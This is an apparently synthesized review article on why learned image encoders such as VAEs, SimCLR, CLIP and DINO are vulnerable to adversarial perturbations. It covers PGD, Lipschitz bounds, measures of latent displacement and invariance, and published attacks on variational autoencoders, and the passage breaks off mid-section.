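# Adversarial vulnerability of learned encoders as a general problem for representation learning

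## Encoders, latent codes and small input changes

An encoder is a trained function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a much shorter list of numbers, $z = f(x)$, called the input's latent code. Papers also call it a representation, an embedding or features. A colour photograph 224 pixels on a side holds about 150,000 numbers, and a standard image encoder turns them into 2,048. The code is useful mainly because images with similar content tend to get similar codes, so a very simple second model, called the head, can identify the content from the code. The head is often a linear classifier. For each class, it multiplies each number in the code by a weight and adds up the products, then it picks the class with the highest total.

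Practitioners train an encoder once and reuse it because training it takes the most computing. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with 7 billion parameters on unlabelled images, then froze its weights and trained heads on its codes. With a suitable head, the frozen encoder beat specialised systems that other groups had tuned for object detection and for segmentation (sorting every pixel into a category). One pass through such an encoder can serve several tasks, which saves computing, and a laboratory with few labelled images can get by with training only a head. However, if the encoder produces a bad code for an image, every head that relies on it receives that bad code.

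### Four ways to train an encoder

The most direct way to build an encoder is to train a classifier on labeled data, such as ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and then discard its last layer. The remaining layers form an encoder, and its codes are useful for many tasks besides the original one.

A second family of encoders learns by reconstruction, without labels. An autoencoder joins the encoder to a decoder, a network that tries to rebuild the input from the code, and training penalises the difference between the input and the rebuilt version. Because the code is short, the encoder has to keep the information that most helps the decoder rebuild the input. The variational autoencoder (VAE) belongs to this family.

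Other methods match two views of one image. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which makes two versions of each image by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring it. Training pulls the codes of the two versions together and pushes the codes of different images apart, hence the name contrastive learning. A linear head on the frozen encoder then reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, level with a standard network trained on labels from the start.

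Pushing the codes of different images apart matters because an encoder that gave every image the same code would match all pairs of views perfectly. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) describes how self-distillation instead avoids this collapse by making the two branches of the training set-up unequal. In DINO, the predecessor of DINOv3, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output on a different view of the same image. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) explains that the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, rather than being trained directly.

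The last family matches images to text. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between the image and text codes of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The resulting model, CLIP, can classify images without a trained classification head. The text encoder turns the class names into codes, which serve as the weights of a linear classifier.

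### The VAE and its objective

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE. Its encoder outputs two values for each number in the code, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, so an image corresponds to a small cloud of possible codes. The notation for this cloud is $q(z|x)$. The decoder works in the other direction and gives $p(x|z)$, the probability of an image given a code. There is also a prior, $p(z)$, which is a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 in every dimension. Training maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

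$$\text{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term measures reconstruction. It is the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given a code, averaged over many codes drawn from the encoder's distribution for that image. If the decoder's output is a normal distribution of fixed width around a predicted image, this term amounts to a penalty on the squared pixel error.

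The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It acts as a charge for moving the cloud away from the prior. For bell curves it has a simple form:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

A dimension with mean 0 and spread 1 matches the prior and incurs no penalty, but it carries no information if it has those values for every image. A dimension with mean 2 and spread 0.1 specifies the code much more precisely and incurs a penalty of about 3.8. The encoder therefore learns to depart from the prior only as far as the improvement in reconstruction justifies the penalty.

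The sum of the two terms is called the evidence lower bound because it can never exceed $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the whole model assigns to the image (the "evidence"). The gap equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the exact distribution that the decoder implies for that image. When a head needs a single code, researchers usually take the mean of the encoder's distribution.

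### How small is a small change?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would not. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such inputs for every deep network they tried. Researchers limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, which usually caps the change to each pixel in each colour channel but lets the attacker change all the pixels at once.

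The units are a nuisance. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many papers rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and some report the average change over the image where others report the largest. The average often appears as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, where a higher figure means a smaller change:

$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change in levels}}$$

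| Limit | On the 0–1 scale | In brightness levels | What it caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 8/255 | about 0.03 | 8 | the change to any pixel |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | about 25 | the change to any pixel |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | about 76 | the change to any pixel |
| PSNR of 40 dB | 0.01 | about 2.55 | the root-mean-square change |

Limiting the average change to an image with a minimum PSNR is different from limiting the change to each pixel. With a minimum of 40 dB, an attacker can change a few pixels a great deal if the rest barely change. An attacker who changes every pixel by the full 8 levels allowed under a per-pixel limit produces an image with a PSNR of about 30 dB, which is below the 40 dB minimum.

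How large a change counts as small also depends on the images. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST, whose handwritten digits stay legible under heavy speckling, but only 8 levels (about 0.03) on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They also point out that budgets above 0.5 per pixel make no sense, because an attacker could then turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

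### Projected gradient descent

Random noise within these budgets usually does little harm, so an attacker has to search for a harmful change. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the usual benchmark attack. One step looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t))\big)$$

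Here $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, typically the classifier's error on the correct label. The attack starts at a random point inside the budget and computes the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise $J$. The sign function keeps only this direction, so every pixel moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget. The attack repeats the gradient computation, step and projection a set number of times.

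With a budget of 8 levels, a pixel with brightness 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and each gradient step makes it brighter by 2, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109. That last value is out of bounds, so the projection returns it to 108.

Repeated small steps make a stronger attack than one large step. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and got 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. A single large step within the budget of 8 levels cut this to 32.7%, and the repeated steps of PGD cut it to 3.5%.

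PGD can also attack an encoder that has no head. Kowalczuk and colleagues set $J$ to the distance between the codes of the altered and original images, $\|f(x^t) - f(x)\|_2$, and ran 20 steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The random start is necessary here because the distance is at its minimum, zero, at the original image, so the gradient there gives no useful direction.

The figures above are either clean accuracy, measured on unaltered inputs, or adversarial accuracy, measured under a stated attack with a stated budget. Adversarial accuracy depends on the quality of the attack and is best read as an upper limit on robustness, since PGD may miss a harmful change. Mądry and colleagues saw this with one of their own digit classifiers. When they limited the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, PGD found no adversarial examples, even at budgets large enough to alter the digit itself,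 but the network proved much more brittle under an attack that doesn't use gradients.

The attacker's access to the model also matters. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has complete access to the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe outputs. PGD needs gradients and therefore white-box access, but a black-box attacker can run it on a substitute model, and the resulting attack often works on the target too, though less well. Against a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had hardened by training it on adversarial examples, seven steps of PGD left 50.0% accuracy in the white-box case and 64.2% when the attack was computed on a separately trained copy. Reused encoders often fall between the two cases, because anyone can study the weights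 of a published encoder even if the head a company has added to it is secret.

### The Lipschitz constant

An attack tests one image at a time. The Lipschitz constant is a property of the whole function, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

If an encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 5, no input change of size 0.01 can move the code by more than 0.05. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard, so researchers use upper bounds for large networks. Szegedy and colleagues bounded each layer separately, since the product of the layers' constants bounds the constant of the whole network. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the bounds on the eight main layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000. This figure proves little, because a single input change is unlikely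 to be stretched by the maximum amount at every layer. Szegedy and colleagues note that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one rules them out.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on how one measures the input change. In *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. For sufficiently wide networks of a given depth, without bias terms, the constant grows with the square root of the number of pixels if one measures the change by Euclidean length. If one measures it by the largest change to any pixel, as most attacks do, the constant grows in proportion to the number of pixels, because tiny changes to many pixels add up.

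### Is it the VAE, or is it encoders?

VAE encoders do badly under such attacks. Researchers have changed images imperceptibly so that their codes moved close to those of quite different images. The attacks can also reduce the accuracy of heads trained on the codes. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues trained a VAE on coloured handwritten digits, froze the encoder and trained a linear head on the mean codes. The head classified 93.8% of clean digits correctly. Under PGD, its accuracy fell to 5.8% with a budget of 0.1, which is worse than guessing, and to zero with a budget of 0.2.

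There were early signs that the problem extended beyond the VAE to encoders without its noisy codes or its compromise between two terms. In the same month that Kingma and Welling published the VAE, Szegedy and colleagues reported attacks on a classifier trained on top of a plain autoencoder, whose encoder they had kept fixed. They could make it misclassify every training digit with an average distortion of 0.086 on the 0–1 scale, while slightly larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused it to misclassify only 0.8% of them. They also fooled a car detector built on a network that had learned from about 10 million YouTube frames without labels. However, the autoencoder needed larger distortions than their ordinary deep classifiers did (0.086 against about 0.06), so the type of training may make some difference.

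These early cases are only suggestive. A better test compares encoders that differ in their training objective and in as little else as possible. Çağatan and colleagues, for instance, attacked seven encoders trained without labels and one trained with them, all the same size and trained on ImageNet. Such tests matter in practice because an engineer can repair the VAE or use another kind of encoder if the fault lies in the ELBO. If learned encoders in general are fragile, switching encoders helps much less, and the many systems built on frozen encoders such as CLIP and DINO are exposed as well.

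## What it means for an encoder to be fragile

Researchers call an encoder fragile for at least four reasons. A small input change may move the code a long way. An attacker may be able to alter one image so that its code matches another's. Two images with different meanings may get the same code, or the output of a head that uses the code may change. These faults often occur together, but an encoder can have one without the others.

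### Latent displacement

The latent displacement of an image $x$ is the furthest an attacker can move its code within the budget:

$$D_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and the subscript $\infty$ means the budget limits the change to each pixel. On its own, $D_\varepsilon$ means very little, because it depends on the scale of the codes. Multiplying every code by 10 also multiplies the displacement by 10, yet a head with weights a tenth of the size gives exactly the same answers. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020) point out in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* that dividing a function by a large constant likewise makes it look more robust.

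Displacement therefore needs a yardstick. A natural one is the typical distance between the codes of unrelated images:

$$\bar{D}_\varepsilon(x) = \frac{D_\varepsilon(x)}{\text{median}_{x',x''}\,\|f(x') - f(x'')\|}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the attack moved the image's code as far as the typical distance between the codes of two unrelated images. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares networks using a similar ratio, but it first reduces the codes to three dimensions, which may distort the distances.

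Dividing the displacement by the typical distance between codes also prevents an encoder from appearing robust just because its codes barely differ. An encoder that gives every image the same code is useless and has zero displacement, but the typical distance between its codes is also zero, so the ratio is undefined. If the codes differ only in the sixth decimal place, the displacement and the typical distance are both tiny, and the ratio is unaffected.

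Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, instead rank the displacement by the share of image pairs whose codes lie closer together than the attacked and original codes do. They tested seven encoders with the same basic network design, six of them trained without labels. With a budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and 50 steps of PGD, the median share was 99.9% for all seven. With 5 steps it ranged from 14% to 99%, so a weak attack would have made some encoders look much more stable than they are.

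Some researchers measure the angle between codes, which doesn't depend on their scale but can change when the same shift is added to every code. The codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 10 to every number raises the similarity to 0.995, though a linear head can cancel the shift by adjusting a constant for each class. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, subtract the average code before they compute the angle, because the codes of some popular encoders are not centred on zero.

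Even a normalised distance can mislead. Suppose a code has two numbers, each of which typically differs by about 1 between images, and an attack shifts the first by 1. Multiplying the second number by 1,000 raises the typical distance to about 1,000 and lowers the normalised displacement to about 0.001, but a head that relies on the first number is just as vulnerable as before.

Zhu and colleagues get round this by measuring information instead of distance. Their "representation vulnerability" is the largest drop an attacker can cause in the mutual information between input and code, that is, in how much the code reveals about the input. They also prove a limit on every possible head. With $K$ equally common classes, and $I_{\min}$ bits of information left after the worst attack,

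$$\text{adversarial error} \ge 1 - \frac{I_{\min} + 1}{\log_2 K}$$

If one bit survives the attack and there are ten classes, every head misclassifies at least 40% of inputs. For the constant encoder, $I_{\min}$ is zero and the lower bound is 70%, though the true error rate is 90% because the head can only guess. A drawback is that researchers have to estimate the information from samples, since nobody knows the true distribution of photographs.

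### Latent matching

An attacker may want more than to move a code away from where it was. In latent matching, the attacker alters one image, $x$, so that its code approaches that of a chosen target, $y$. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, did this by minimising the distance to the target's code, usually with a budget of 10 brightness levels. They scored the result by how much of the original distance remained:

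$$M_\varepsilon(x \to y) = \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|f(x+\delta) - f(y)\|}{\|f(x) - f(y)\|}$$

A score of 0 means a perfect match, and a score of 1 means no progress. Because codes are denser in some regions than in others, Sabour and colleagues also checked whether the altered image had the same nearest neighbours as the target.

A successful match always requires the code to move far relative to the distance between the two images' codes. A score of 0.2, for example, means the code moved at least 80% of that distance. But a code can also move a long way without coming near any other image's code.

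In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results, for example, untargeted attacks moved codes further than the distance between 99.9% of image pairs. Yet the chance that an attacked code ended up nearer to a randomly chosen other image than to its own original was at most 0.41%, because the attacks had mostly pushed codes outside the region occupied by clean codes.

They then attacked pairs of images towards each other and counted how often the disguised second image lay closer to the first image's code than the disguised first image did. This happened for 34% of pairs with AMDIM, an encoder trained on matching views, and for 92% with MoCo v2, a contrastive encoder. But AMDIM was the worst of the seven encoders on the earlier measure, at 0.41%, so there may be no single ranking of encoders by fragility.

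Matching scores are also hard to compare between encoders. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.03) across six encoders between how closely attacked codes aligned with the target and a separate measure of evidence for the target. Six encoders are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a high similarity score evidently doesn't show that an attack has fully disguised the input as the target.

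### Excessive invariance

An input change that alters the meaning of an image ought to move its code. Excessive invariance is the failure to do so:

$$f(x^*) \approx f(x) \quad \text{although} \quad o(x^*) \neq o(x)$$

Here $o(x)$ is the label a person would give the image. This definition has no perturbation budget, so the two images may look completely different.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed such pairs exactly in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can be run backwards to compute an image from the network's full output. The classifier bases its decision on only part of that output, one number for each class. They combined the class numbers from one image with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second, but the classifier gave them exactly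 the same scores for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. The classifier's error rate on ordinary images was 29.5%, about the same as that of standard networks of the time, and a gradient-based version of the attack had similar success against one of those networks, ResNet-152.

"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes part of the problem to the usual training objective for classifiers, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. The paper tests this by adding a single pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that indicates the class. A standard network made no errors on the training images but got 73.8% of the test digits wrong when the pixel was removed, because it had learned to rely on the pixel and had largely neglected the shape of the digit. The error for the paper's invertible network was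 57.1%. An extra training term that penalised class information in the outputs not used for classification reduced that to 34.7%.

Whether an encoder is excessively invariant depends on which numbers count as the code. The full output of the invertible network has no excessive invariance, because every image has its own output. The excessive invariance arises in the 1,000 class scores. A head trained on an earlier layer of a classifier may still have access to information that the final scores lack.

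The same altered image can also be an example of both excessive invariance and latent matching. Suppose an attacker imperceptibly changes a photograph of a cat so that the encoder gives it the code of a dog. The code is too far from the original cat's, given how little the image changed, and too close to the dog's, given that the images show different animals. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the difference as a change of reference point. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that such pairs are easy to make for standard networks.

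### Why reducing one failure can worsen the other

In a linear encoder, $f(x) = Ax$, excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance are separate failures. The largest singular value of $A$ is the most that the encoder can stretch an input change, while the smallest singular value and the null space (the changes it wipes out) determine its invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, note that these quantities are independent in general, so an encoder can easily have both failures. Any linear encoder that turns 150,528 pixel values into 2,048 numbers wipes out at least 148,480 independent directions of change, which is harmless as long as none of them affects the image's meaning.

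In an example from the same paper, one mistake causes both failures. The task is to tell whether a point with 500 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The classifier measures the point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten of the coordinates, and it still scores nearly 100% on test data. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing the ten omitted coordinates, without changing the classifier's answer. The attacker can also change the answer while keeping a point on the outer sphere, by shrinking the other 490 coordinates and increasing the omitted ten to compensate.

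Making a model more stable can increase its invariance. For example, an encoder might turn each pixel of a handwritten digit black or white, depending on whether its brightness is above 0.5. Since most pixels in MNIST are already close to 0 or 1, small changes have almost no effect on the code. But an attacker can add a grey stroke just below the threshold, so that people read a 1 as a 4 while the code stays the same.

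The underlying problem is that pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry in two ways. In one version they added barely visible noise, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 24.3. In the other they removed the tennis ball, which changed it by only 23.2. A classifier that gives the same answer for every change up to 24.3 will also give the same answer when the ball is removed.

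Tramèr and colleagues turned this into a general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They call a distance misaligned with human judgement if some image of a different class lies closer to $x$ than some image of the same class. If a classifier labels $x$ correctly and gives the same label to every image at least as close as the same-class image, it must mislabel the image of the different class.

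Experiments with people support the argument, at least for digits. In the 2019 study, Jacobsen and colleagues searched for the nearest training digit with a different label, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the original image towards it. Forty people judged the results. When the attack changed only a few pixels (25 in the median case), the label that most people chose changed for 55% of the images. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.3, the label changed for 21%. A classifier hardened against changes to a few pixels agreed with the people on only 38% of the successful few-pixel attacks, less often than an undefended one did. Tramèr and colleagues also broke a classifier with a mathematical guarantee that its answer would not change if the alterations stayed within a set budget. They made alterations within that budget that led people to see a different digit, while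 the classifier's answer stayed the same.

It is less clear how far this trade-off applies to encoders. Tramèr and colleagues state it for a classifier's decisions, not for its internal layers. A decision either changes or it doesn't, whereas a code can move by less than any reasonable limit on displacement, and the shift may still affect a head's output. The trade-off also matters mainly at budgets large enough to alter the input's meaning, which a change of 8 levels to a colour photograph rarely does.

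### A changed decision

The failure that users notice is a wrong answer from the head, $h$:

$$h(f(x+\delta)) \neq h(f(x)), \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad o(x+\delta) = o(x)$$

The last condition excludes changes that alter the meaning, since the answer should then change.

This failure can occur even when the code ends up somewhere unremarkable. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, attacked three image classifiers to make them choose a wrong class. On average, the attacked codes were 1.07 to 1.34 times as far from codes of their original class as those codes were from each other. A large displacement can also leave one head's answer unchanged while flipping another's, depending on which parts of the code each head uses.

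Codes and decisions are therefore best measured separately. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a study of chest X-ray encoders, uses two measures. The first is the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed outputs of a small network on top of each frozen encoder. The second is a score for how well a classifier still separates patients with a disease from those without.

### Blur, compression and noise

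All the definitions with a budget concern the worst change an attacker can find, rather than ordinary damage to an image. Pulfer and colleagues call resistance to ordinary damage "robustness" and resistance to attack "security". They froze a small version of DINOv2 and trained one head to classify photographs and another to segment them.

| Change to the image | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score (overlap with the true regions) |
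|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| JPEG compression (quality 50) | 95.8% | 81.2% |
| Doubled brightness | 95.3% | 81.2% |
| Blur | 94.5% | 80.3% |
| Flip from top to bottom | 87.9% | 61.0% |
| Attack on the task's own head (PSNR of 40 dB) | 0.0% | 11.8% |

Doubling the brightness changes the pixels far more than the attack does, yet it costs only one percentage point of classification accuracy.

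A rough calculation shows how an encoder can tolerate random noise but fail under attack. Suppose one number in the code is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of equal size. If every pixel changes by 8 levels in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the sum grows with $\sqrt{n}$. An attacker picks each direction so that all the effects add up, and the change grows with $n$. For 150,528 pixel values, the attack changes the sum about 388 times as much as the noise typically does. Real encoders are not simple weighted sums, but the example shows why an encoder's good results under blur or noise are weak evidence that it can withstand attacks. A successful attack also doesn't imply that the encoder will have trouble with ordinary images. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping an attacked image can undo their attack.

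### The general claim

The claim that fragility is a general problem of learned encoders combines three premises:

1. Encoders of many kinds show large displacement within budgets that people do not notice.
2. The displacement has a shared cause.
3. Displaced codes harm the systems that use them.

The premise about large displacement is the easiest to test, by comparing normalised displacement across families of encoders. An ordinary training method that reliably produced small displacement without losing clean accuracy would be strong evidence against the premise. A failed attack would be much weaker evidence, as the results with 5 and 50 steps of PGD show.

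Even if every family of encoders were unstable, the cause could differ between families. The cause might be the ELBO in VAEs and the choice of image pairs in contrastive learning. If the cause is shared, changing the data or the network design, for example, should raise or lower displacement in the same way across families. Testing whether attacks on one encoder work on another would also help, though two encoders could have the same weakness without failing on the same images.

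The harm a fragile encoder causes depends on the whole system that uses it. An attack may move a code a long way in directions that no head uses, or move it only slightly but enough to change a diagnosis. Assessing harm therefore requires measuring the accuracy of heads, search engines and decoders under attack, and considering what a realistic attacker would know about them. Harm can be widespread even if different kinds of encoder are fragile for different reasons, but engineers would then probably have to find a separate repair for each kind.

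## Attacks on variational autoencoders

A VAE gives an attacker more possible targets than an encoder alone, because its decoder turns an altered code back into an image. *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes a scenario in which two people share a VAE so that they can send each other short codes instead of full images. An attacker posts a web page with a picture of a kitten that has been altered so that its code decodes to something else. The sender sees a kitten and sends the code, and the receiver gets, for example, a request to pay money into the attacker's bank account. The attacker needs a copy of the VAE but does not have to tamper with the transmission.

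### Three targets

Kos and colleagues built attacks on three parts of such a system. Each attack starts from an image $x$ and searches for an altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|x^* - x\|_2 + \mathcal{L}(x^*)$$

The first term penalises changes to the image, with weight $\lambda$. The size of the change has no fixed limit, so the balance between keeping it small and making the attack succeed varies from attack to attack. The second term depends on the target. In the table, $f$ and $h$ are again the encoder and the head (here a classifier), $g$ is the decoder, and $y$ is an image of the kind the attacker wants the receiver to see.

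| Target | What $\mathcal{L}(x^*)$ measures | Root-mean-square change (MNIST) | Seconds per 1,000 images (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the code | error of $h(f(x^*))$ relative to the attacker's chosen class | 0.120 | 277 |
| Reconstruction | the VAE's training loss, with $g(f(y))$ as the image to reproduce | 0.131 | 734 |
| Code | $\|f(x^*) - f(y)\|_2$ | 0.105 | 236 |

The reconstruction attack is slow because it runs the decoder at every step. The changes are not tiny (0.105 is about 27 brightness levels), but random noise of a similar size had no significant effect on the reconstructions.

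Most of the reported results are for a VAE-GAN, a VAE trained with an extra network that learns to distinguish its reconstructions from real images. On MNIST, the classifier attack looks close to perfect when measured only by the classifier's output. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to zero for nine of the ten target digits and to 2% for the other, and it nearly always predicted the digit the attacker had chosen.

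But the decoder often failed to produce the chosen digit. Kos and colleagues tested this by putting each reconstruction back through the encoder and classifier. When the chosen digit was 4, no reconstruction was classified as a 4, and most looked like a 5. Attacks that aimed for the average code of the 4s succeeded between 54% and 100% of the time, depending on the starting digit. They attribute the decoder's failures to the classifier sometimes giving confident answers for codes far from those of ordinary images, which the decoder can't turn into a plausible digit.

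Attacking the reconstruction directly worked as well as attacking the code on MNIST and slightly better on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. But on SVHN, a collection of cropped photographs of house numbers, it produced about 5 convincing zeros in 100 attempts, compared with about 85 for the attack on the code.

### Matching the target's code distribution

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, developed a similar attack at about the same time. They first tried to push the reconstruction towards the target image, but this only made it blurry, so they attacked the code instead. Because a VAE's encoder outputs a cloud of possible codes, they compared whole clouds:

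$$\min_{\delta}\; D_{KL}\big(q(z|x+\delta)\,\|\,q(z|y)\big) + C\|\delta\|$$

The constant $C$ sets the price of changing the image, whose pixels must also stay between black and white. If the altered image's cloud has means $\mu_{a,j}$ and spreads $\sigma_{a,j}$, and the target's has $\mu_{y,j}$ and $\sigma_{y,j}$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \sum_j \left[\log\frac{\sigma_{y,j}}{\sigma_{a,j}} + \frac{\sigma_{a,j}^2 + (\mu_{a,j}-\mu_{y,j})^2}{2\sigma_{y,j}^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

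The same gap between means adds more to the divergence when the target's cloud is narrow. If both clouds have a spread of 0.1 in some dimension, a gap of 0.5 adds 12.5 to the divergence, but if both have a spread of 1, it adds only 0.125. The attack can therefore reduce the divergence most by matching the target in the dimensions that the encoder specifies precisely, which tend to carry information about the image.

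It is hard to say when such an attack has succeeded, since a reconstruction can resemble the target more or less closely. Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of $C$ on each of 25 random pairs of images and plotted the change to the input against the remaining distance between the reconstruction and the target. The curves fell in a nearly straight line until the code essentially matched the target's, and then went flat. They didn't show the sudden drop the researchers had hoped for, where a little extra distortion would bring the reconstruction much closer to the target. The curves flattened well before the distortion was as large as the difference between the two images. VAEs were slightly harder to attack than plain autoencoders, and models of MNIST digits were much harder to attack than models of house numbers.

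### Are autoencoders harder to attack than classifiers?

Tabacof and colleagues found that changes large enough to fool a classifier barely affected an autoencoder's reconstructions, and concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers. At face value, this is evidence against the idea that VAE encoders are especially fragile, but the two attacks had very different goals. The first had to change which of ten labels the classifier chose, while the second had to make the decoder produce a whole different image.

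Tabacof and colleagues also found that part of the contrast comes from how classifiers convert their scores for each class (logits) into probabilities. As the attack distorted the image more, the scores changed roughly linearly, much like the autoencoder's reconstructions, but the probabilities changed abruptly. With two classes, raising the wrong class's lead in score from −2 to 2 raises its probability from 12% to 88%. The attack succeeds once that lead is positive, whereas a reconstruction has no such threshold.

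The VAE-GAN results of Kos and colleagues allow a fairer comparison, because the classifier and the decoder received codes from the same encoder. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer almost every time, while the decoder often produced an image other than the attacker's target. This suggests that the difficulty lay in controlling an entire image, not in attacking the encoder. Cemgil and colleagues' linear head collapsed under attack, which supports this interpretation. A decoder that is hard to control doesn't protect a system that uses only the codes.

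### How resistance depends on the attack

Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, reduced the distortion curves to a single score. They rescaled both axes to run from 0 to 1, measured the area under the curve and multiplied it by 100. On the horizontal axis, 1 is enough distortion to replace the original image with the target. On the vertical axis, 0 is the model's best reconstruction of the target. A score near 100 means that the attack achieved almost nothing.

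They compared a simple VAE, a convolutional VAE (whose layers scan the image for local patterns) and DRAW, a VAE that builds its picture over several steps. DRAW can also use an attention mechanism, which restricts each step to a small window of the image. With three datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CelebA), two code sizes and two attack targets, there were 72 combinations. They tested each one on 20 pairs of images with 51 values of $C$. The scores below are averages over the three datasets.

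| Model | Attack on the code | Attack on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 25 | 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that both the repeated steps and the attention mechanism make DRAW more resistant. The evidence is fairly good for attention, which raised the score in every comparison, but weaker for repeated steps. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raised the score from 19 to 75 when the attack targeted the code, but barely changed it (27 and 26) when the attack targeted the reconstruction. An attacker can choose whichever target works better, so 16-step DRAW without attention is about as vulnerable as the simple VAE.

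The score of 95 is suspicious for another reason. An attacker could simply fade the original image into the target. If the autoencoder reconstructed the blended images faithfully, the curve would be a straight diagonal and the score would be about 50. An attack that scores 95 does far worse than this crude method, so the high score is probably due more to the search for a harmful change getting stuck than to any robustness in DRAW.

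Even so, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues report that no attack on any of the models reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

### Stronger regularisation and deeper models

Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2021), in *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks*, tested two variants of the VAE that seemed likely to be more robust. The β-VAE multiplies the divergence term of the ELBO by a constant β, and a larger β keeps the codes closer to the prior. NVAE is a much deeper model with many levels of code, whose top levels set the broad layout of the image and whose lower levels fill in detail.

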